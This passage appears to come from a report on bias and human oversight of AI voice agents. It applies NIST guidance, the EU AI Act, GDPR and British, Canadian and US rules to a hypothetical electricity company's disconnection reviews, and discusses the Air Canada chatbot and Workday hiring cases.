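Datasets are a problem because developers tend to start with the data they can get. In one of its few remarks about speech, SP 1270 notes that people who aren't native English speakers are less likely to use a voice assistant, so a developer who trains the next version on frequent users will learn less about them. The electricity company could make the same mistake with its tests. Callers who hang up after the agent mishears them twice leave very short recordings, so an engineer who picks only complete calls for the test set will leave them out.

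The guidance recommends testing under realistic conditions, with separate results for each group of users. But it warns that comparing groups can miss problems for people with disabilities, because two people with the same disability may need different help. The agent might do as well on average with disabled callers as with everyone else, but understand nothing that one of them says. That caller still needs the key that connects her to an adviser.

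Some measures of fairness also conflict with one another. Suppose 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong for callers with one accent and 1% for everyone else, and nothing in a call shows which decisions are wrong. A well-calibrated score then gives every call in the first group a 5% risk and every other call a 1% risk. Among callers whose decisions were correct, those in the first group get a score five times as high as the rest, so they wait for a reviewer more often. Giving everyone the same score would even out the waits but make the score wrong for both groups. Schwartz and colleagues note that no system can satisfy both kinds of fairness except in special cases. The company avoids the choice for disconnections, because a reviewer hears all 400, but it has to choose for payment plans.

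The guidance also divides an AI project into four stages.

| Stage | What the guidance asks | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-design | Whether the problem needs AI, and who has the power to decide that | Should customers register ventilators through a phone agent at all? |
| Design and development | Which sources of bias the team has found, and whether its remedies work | What are the vendor's error rates by accent on telephone audio? |
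| Deployment | Whether the system works as expected with real users | Which groups' letters go to the wrong address? |
| Test and evaluation, throughout | Whether findings lead to changes in the other stages | Do misheard addresses become new test calls? |

A company that buys its software still makes decisions in the first two stages, though it may think those stages belong to the vendor. The vendor decided how to build the speech model, but using it to arrange disconnections was the company's choice. Schwartz and colleagues describe how several American cities took an algorithm designed for preliminary screening of homeless people and used it as a full assessment of their needs. Its developers then began to withdraw it.

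### A person in the loop

Schwartz and colleagues call it a "problematic assumption" that a person can oversee an algorithm effectively and objectively, and note that most of the research concerns older forms of automation. Organisations often put experts to work with an AI system without stating who has authority over the decision. An expert may also use the software's apparent objectivity to hide her own bias. For example, a recruiter who already doubted an applicant with a strong accent can point to the low score.

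SP 1270 concludes that relying on professionals to check the software at the end of the process is "not a viable approach". It also lists a human in the loop among the important ways to reduce bias. The two positions are compatible if the reviewer is one safeguard among several and has real support, but SP 1270 doesn't specify what that support should be. NIST said it would develop formal guidance on how to combine people and software. Until it does, the experiments on reviewers described earlier are more useful to the electricity company.

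Most of the practical advice on oversight is about the reviewer's organisation. The company should monitor results by group after launch, which raises privacy questions because it requires data on callers' age or ethnicity. It should also give customers a way to appeal, write down who does what at each stage, and tie pay and promotion to reducing risk as well as to speed.

Two of the ideas come from banking. "Effective challenge" means that experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change them. Under the "three lines of defence", separate teams build a model, manage its risks and audit it. Schwartz and colleagues accept that three teams may be too many for a small organisation.

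The guidance also recommends making a specific team, and often a specific person, responsible for managing bias. Large lenders have a chief model risk officer for this. But the guidance adds that accountability for bias can't rest on one individual. The responsibility matrix fits this advice because different people answer for different rows. A head of bias who was accountable for every row would take the blame for targets she had no power to change.

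### What commenters wanted from the draft

NIST published a first version, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), in June 2021 and asked for public comments. Four of the replies NIST posted concern who should answer for a failure, and the 2022 text does not fully resolve the issues raised in any of them.

Deborah Hagar, who runs a foundation for sustainable communities, wanted accountability attached to the points where people intervene in a decision. She cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes executives answer for their companies' accounts, as an example. The draft had mentioned "clear lines of accountability" only in passing. The final version has a passage on accountability, but it makes teams and managers responsible without tying that responsibility to particular interventions, so a company could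 follow it closely and still not know who answers for approving the Friday disconnection.

Doug Verret, an engineer, objected that a model made of separate stages can't detect bias that arises between them, and asked for a way to trace it from one stage to the next. Schwartz and colleagues added a fourth stage, continuous testing, to the draft's three, and asked the organisation that uses a model to assess it with the producer after any retraining. This helps, but they gave no method for following a bias through a handover. The STPA drawing is better suited to this, and it has already exposed the gap between the medical register and the crew's job sheet.

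John Raffensperger asked NIST to "declare the actors" in its draft guidance on bias. He first took the draft's passive sentences for a minor copy-editing matter, then grew worried about them. A sentence that requires a check without saying who does it leaves the most important question open. The final version names more actors. For example, it tells the model developer to keep testing whether remedies for bias still work. But it also contains sentences such as "A compatibility analysis should be performed", which any team could leave to another. Raffensperger also suggested that regulators could make developers sign software specifications, as engineers sign bridge designs. NIST, which is not a regulator, didn't adopt this.

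The draft guidance recommended rejecting fraudulent or pseudoscientific tools before anyone built them. Michael Magrath of OneSpan asked who would reject a flawed design, and listed developers, providers, expert auditors and governing bodies as candidates. The final version repeats the advice in its discussion of testing and deployment but still doesn't name anyone to carry it out.

The civil liberties group ACLU (2021) also asked NIST to show the points at which developers could stop building or using a tool. In a joint comment, 20 civil rights and community organisations said that NIST had failed to ask whether to build a technology at all, and that its draft concentrated on repairing the algorithm. NIST responded to the complaint about the algorithm. In its account of the changes, Schwartz said that the main difference was a new emphasis on the society in which people use AI. The final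 text recommends an assessment before release and mentions that a system may have to be retired, but it doesn't give anyone the job of stopping a system's development or use.

### The framework under revision

SP 1270 supports NIST's broader *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released in January 2023. The framework is also voluntary, and it sorts its advice into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

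Under the framework, an organisation should document who is responsible for AI risks and distinguish the people who work with a system from those who oversee it. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The organisation should define, assess and document its process for human oversight. It should evaluate the bias problems it has identified and record the results. It should also assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, which partly answers Magrath.

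The electricity company could do nearly all of this with its register and responsibility matrix, but it could also do it badly. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a document describing the review of disconnections would fit the framework's wording on oversight even if it showed that reviewers caught one error in ten.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association and eight other trade groups asked the government to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They wrote that companies had invested heavily in the framework and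 valued its common vocabulary and flexibility. In August 2026 NIST's website still listed the revision as in progress.

The instruction doesn't mention measuring bias, so those passages may survive. SP 1270 is a separate document, and in May 2026, more than four years after Schwartz and colleagues published it, its publication page carried no notice of revision or withdrawal. But its section recommending diverse development teams uses the language that the White House wants removed from the framework. The company should keep a copy of each document it used and record the version.

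The electricity company is British, so it should also read the guidance on AI and data protection from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The 2023 edition added advice on fairness across the life of an AI system. Fairness there covers more than equal error rates, including whether people would reasonably expect an organisation to use their data as it does. The ICO also warns that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed the case. In 2025 it put the guidance under review because of a new data law. Unlike NIST, the ICO can issue fines and enforces the law its guidance explains, though the guidance itself isn't law.

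### Three additions at the electricity company

The company needs to hold a review for systemic bias before it buys the agent. The product owner describes what the agent would do. A debt charity and customers who depend on medical equipment explain how it could fail them, and the compliance officer challenges the plan. The senior executive then approves or refuses the purchase.

This review changes the register row "Medical registration never made". The existing safeguards, such as making the agent ask about equipment, only help callers whom the agent understands, so the company should also take registrations by post, online and through a human adviser. The review also adds a row, "Company buys an agent that some customers can't use", for which the senior executive is accountable.

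The same meeting is also the place to discuss the system's full cost. In its letter, the ACLU asked NIST to make clear that the cost of an automated system includes oversight, safeguards and compensation for wrong decisions. At £4 each, the 928 reviews a month calculated earlier cost £3,712. If the agent saves the company £3,000 a month in advisers' time, the company loses £712 a month before paying any compensation.

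To check for statistical bias, the company must test for errors by accent group before launch and after every change to the model. The results affect the register's rows on misheard addresses and the lost "not". Because a word error rate can hide that loss, the company could record people from each group refusing a disconnection in their own words, over an ordinary phone line, and count how often the transcript preserves the refusal. If the agent loses the "not" in 2 of 500 recordings for one group and 10 of 500 for another, the register should have a separate row for the second group, with a higher occurrence score.

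The company can check for human bias with the planted calls it already uses to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It records the same wrong disconnection in two accents and gives each reviewer only one version. If reviewers stop 60 of 100 planted errors in one accent and 45 of 100 in the other, the gap is unlikely to be chance. They may find the second accent hard to follow, or they may take those callers less seriously. The company can separate the two explanations by asking reviewers to write down what the caller said. If they wrote it down correctly and still approved the disconnection, matching reviewers to callers' dialects won't solve the problem.

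| Kind of bias | New check | Register rows it changes | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Review before purchase | Medical registration never made; new row for an agent that some customers can't use | Senior executive refuses the purchase or pays for other ways to register |
| Statistical | Error tests by accent group | Final warning sent to a misheard address; "not" lost from a refusal | Product owner delays letters, changes the script or changes vendor |
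| Human | The same planted error in different accents | Disconnection booked despite a medical monitor; "not" lost from a refusal | Operations manager stops bookings until reviewers catch enough errors |
| Human | Monthly count of approvals without playback, by accent group | Reviewer overruled by time targets | Senior executive changes the targets |

For each check, the last column lists a role that can reject something, which is what the commenters asked NIST for. The row on wrong payment dates doesn't change, because the text message works whatever the customer's accent.

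### Few numbers and little about speech

Several commenters found the 2021 draft hard to use. Verret wrote that it told him to be aware of one thing after another without explaining how. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, which studies the effects of medicines across populations, struggled to find recommendations for identifying or managing bias and suggested a new title. NIST changed the title from "A Proposal for" to "Towards a Standard for" and added more advice. But the final version is still a survey of problems and promising remedies, none of which it describes as a cure.

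The guidance contains little about speech. Apart from the remark about voice assistants, the closest example is a hiring system that was supposed to judge personality from tone of voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. German journalists found that applicants scored higher when they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. That is a good reason to distrust such products, but it doesn't help a company decide how many misheard addresses are too many. Schwartz and colleagues give no word error rates or method for testing accents, and they don't discuss cases where a sound should change a decision.

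The guidance cites one numerical threshold, in a footnote about hiring. Under American guidelines on employee selection, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. A recruiter who uses software to rank recorded interviews could apply this directly. If the software shortlists 45% of applicants with one accent and 30% of those with another, the ratio is 0.67, so the recruiter should investigate.

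The same rule would mislead the electricity company. Suppose the agent handles 95% of calls correctly for one accent group and 80% for another. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, but the second group has four times the error rate, and some of those errors could lead to a disconnection. The company therefore has to set its own limit for each kind of failure. It should do this before it sees the test results, because a manager who has already paid for the agent will be tempted to accept whatever it scores.

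## What does the law require of reviewers, vendors and operators?

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the electricity company could still give its reviewer a screen with no play button. Laws on AI and personal data leave less choice. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. The Act generally doesn't cover a phone line that serves only British homes, so suppose the company also supplies customers in Ireland.

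### The vendor designs, the company staffs

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of "high-risk" systems between the vendor (the provider) and the company using the system (the deployer). Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output correctly, overriding it and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

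Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions recordings. A product that makes playback impossible arguably still breaches Article 14, because a reviewer who can't hear the call can hardly interpret "schedule disconnection, Friday" correctly. If the product has playback but the company allows two minutes for a four-minute review, the problem falls under Article 26.

A company can also become a provider without meaning to. If its personnel department uses a general-purpose phone agent to interview and rank applicants, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to the company. The amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original vendor to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. However, the vendor has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed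 into a high-risk one. Buyers should check the contract for such a statement, because it could leave them responsible for a model they can't inspect.

### Which voice systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatch, filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The list would cover TRIDENT's queue if a European emergency service used it, and it would also cover software that ranks recorded job interviews.

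Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being classified as high-risk, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not for a system that profiles people, as a model that scores applicants does. In a cascade, if the recogniser's transcript feeds a score that influences the decision on an applicant, the recogniser and the scoring model count as one system under the draft, even if the vendor argues that its recogniser only transcribes.

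Disconnections are harder to classify. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity. The draft limits these to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which a phone agent doesn't do. The draft also requires that the operator be one its government has identified as critical.

The amendment, adopted two months after the draft appeared, complicates this because it excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of service efficiency or automation but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that books a crew may seem like routine automation, but its failure could endanger a customer who relies on a ventilator. The disconnection agent probably still falls outside the list because it handles customers' accounts and doesn't operate the network, but this interpretation is untested.

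Payment plans could be more heavily regulated than disconnections. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the Act's introductory text gives access to electricity as one of the reasons. An agent that judges whether a customer can keep up with instalments might therefore be high-risk, while the same agent's power to disconnect her might not be. The failure register, however, ranks disconnections above payment plans.

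These readings could change. The European Commission published the guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and they are not yet final.

### Listening for emotion

The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the voice. One example in the European Commission's draft is a call centre that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume, perhaps to transfer angry callers to a human agent. The draft classes this as high-risk. The Commission also has serious doubts about the science, because people show emotion differently across cultures and situations.

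Emotion recognition has been illegal at work and in education in the EU since February 2025, with limited exceptions. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the workplace ban to job applicants. Small differences in what the software detects can therefore change its legal status.

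| What the software does | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Detects a medical monitor | Not emotion recognition, because the sound reveals no emotion |
| Notes that a caller has raised her voice | Not emotion recognition, unless the system infers anger from it |
| Infers a customer's distress from her voice | High-risk |
| Infers an adviser's anger from his voice | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
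| Scores an applicant's enthusiasm from her tone | Banned, with the same exceptions |
| Finds "I'm desperate" in a transcript | Not emotion recognition, because text isn't biometric data |

The legal rules in the table give companies an awkward incentive to have their voice agents ignore distress. In Mangla's tests, voice agents took payments from sobbing callers, and written rules about the caller's state seemed to help. But a company that tells its agent to listen for distress may take on all the duties of a high-risk system, which it would otherwise avoid. The law doesn't ban listening for distress, and these duties should not apply to the equipment detector at all.

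Some disclosure duties already apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that since 2 August 2026 an AI phone line has had to identify itself aloud at the start of a call and remind callers during longer ones. A company that analyses callers' mood must tell them. A tool that only assists a human adviser, who gives the final answer, doesn't have to identify itself as AI.

### What changes in December 2027

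The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. AI systems in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as lifts and medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Most of the voice systems discussed here follow the earlier date, though a triage tool sold as a medical device could follow the later one. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another extension if the standards are late again.

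Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An interview-ranking product that a vendor sells in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Replacing its speech model might count as a significant change, but the vendor has an interest in calling the change minor. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many emergency lines, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

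Until then, the Act's main rule on training reviewers is weak. From February 2025, Article 4 required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. Under the amendment, they need only take measures that support this understanding. The rule covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones, so it would apply to the disconnection reviewer, but a short online course might satisfy it.

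The amendment does help with testing for bias, because companies that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they follow strict safeguards. The electricity company therefore has a clearer legal basis for comparing error rates between groups of its Irish customers.

### Who controls the causes of automation bias?

Article 14 is unusual because it names a psychological bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. Article 26, on deployers, doesn't mention this tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer, as the reviewer's employer, controls her workload, training and working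 environment, and how far she answers for her decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier trace the mismatch to European product-safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product. Under that approach, a vendor could claim to comply by adding a warning to the manual that people tend to trust machines. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. They also think Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that "necessary support" obliges employers to deal with the causes under their control. This is plausible and would reduce the mismatch considerably, but they present it as an interpretation, and an employer could dispute it.

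Automation bias is also hard to prove. A single wrong approval isn't enough, since careful reviewers make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on a series of decisions. They describe testing the oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers will impose the cost on every high-risk system. The electricity company already runs such a test with its planted calls. If reviewers caught 10 of 100 planted errors and the company changed nothing, those results would be stronger evidence against it than time stamps would be.

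### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

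Under 2018 guidelines from European data-protection authorities, an employer can't avoid Article 22 just by having somebody click "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. As a counterexample, it cites the grading algorithm used in 2020 by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, where an external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS suggests that organisations treat a system as automated by default if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That is practical advice, since the document disclaims any legal interpretation.

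The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case didn't involve voice, but the reasoning fits the recruiter described earlier, who opens only the top twenty of 300 recorded interviews. Under the ruling, a vendor that calculates the scores itself could also be treated as making the decision, even if the employer sends the rejections.

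Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act requires a competent person to be in place, whereas the court in SCHUFA looked at what determined the outcome. A company whose trained reviewer has full authority but approves every disconnection could meet the AI Act's requirement while its decisions still count as automated under the GDPR.

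### The British rule since February 2026

The electricity company's British customers come under different rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. These allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, provided the company tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

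The rule is stricter when a decision relies even partly on sensitive data, including health data. The company needs either the customer's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis. Otherwise, a person must be meaningfully involved before the decision. A disconnection check that consults the medical register arguably uses health data, so it would probably fall under this rule. An agent that never checked the register might fall outside it, although it would be much more dangerous.

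For decisions under the looser rule, human intervention can come after the decision is made. The customer with the monitor could ask for a person once she learned about Friday's booking, but the new provisions don't suspend the booking while she waits. Ofgem also restricts disconnections, and the company has to follow its rules whichever data rule applies.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, is closer to the failure register. It binds federal departments, which must complete a questionnaire that assigns each project an impact level from I to IV, based partly on whether the effects are reversible and how long they last. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

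If the directive covered the electricity company, a system that could cut off power to a ventilator should be rated level III or IV, and one that only set payment dates level I or II. But the directive rates each project as a whole, so if a department assessed the entire phone line at once, one dangerous decision would determine how all the others were treated, as described earlier.

American federal agencies follow Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Unlike the Canadian directive, the memorandum has no level at which a person must always make the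 final decision. It also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive the practices in some cases.

Neither document binds private employers, but California has had binding regulations on automated decision systems in employment since 1 October 2025. They warn that software which analyses an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate on grounds such as disability or national origin. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. The regulations don't require anyone to listen to the interview, so an employer could comply without a reviewer as long as the software didn't discriminate.

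### An airline's chatbot and a hiring platform

Most of these rules set duties in advance. Two North American cases concern who answers after something has gone wrong, and neither involved voice.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its principle would easily apply to a phone agent that promises a customer her supply is safe. That promise would be harder to prove, because a caller usually has to ask the company for its recording, whereas the passenger had a screenshot of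 the chat.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing a vendor of hiring software. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and says it screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his central claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, but they show that a vendor may have to defend such claims itself.

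### The rules applied to the electricity company

| Action | Does the law require a person to review it? | Who has the duty | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a disconnection | In Britain, beforehand if it uses health data and no exception applies; otherwise on request. In Ireland, the GDPR requires a person unless an exception applies | The company | Recording, whether the reviewer played it, her reason, and proof that she could refuse |
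| Set or refuse a payment plan | In Britain, usually on request. In Ireland, oversight from December 2027 if the agent judges creditworthiness | The company; the vendor for design | The rule applied, the data used, and any challenge by the customer |
| Infer distress from a caller's voice | In Ireland, oversight from December 2027 and notice to callers already | The vendor for design; the company for staffing and notice | The wording of the notice, reviewers' training, and logs |
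| Miss a medical registration | No specific duty to review | The company, under Ofgem's rules on vulnerable customers | Results of the random sample |

Human review on request would come too late in the medical monitor case. The failure register requires a reviewer to listen before anyone schedules a crew. The company should apply that rule to all 400 disconnections, without first working out which ones used health data.

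The law also sets few standards for how well a reviewer must perform. Meaningful involvement requires authority and a real assessment, but none of these rules sets a minimum catch rate or requires planted calls. A company could probably comply with them, as with NIST's framework, even if its reviewer missed most errors.

The law covers the missed registration least. Laws on automated decisions apply once somebody has made a decision, and here the agent did nothing. Ofgem expects suppliers to take reasonable steps to identify customers who need extra help, but it doesn't require them to listen to calls in which the agent took no action. The company's 300 random reviews each month are voluntary, so they are the easiest part of its budget to cut.
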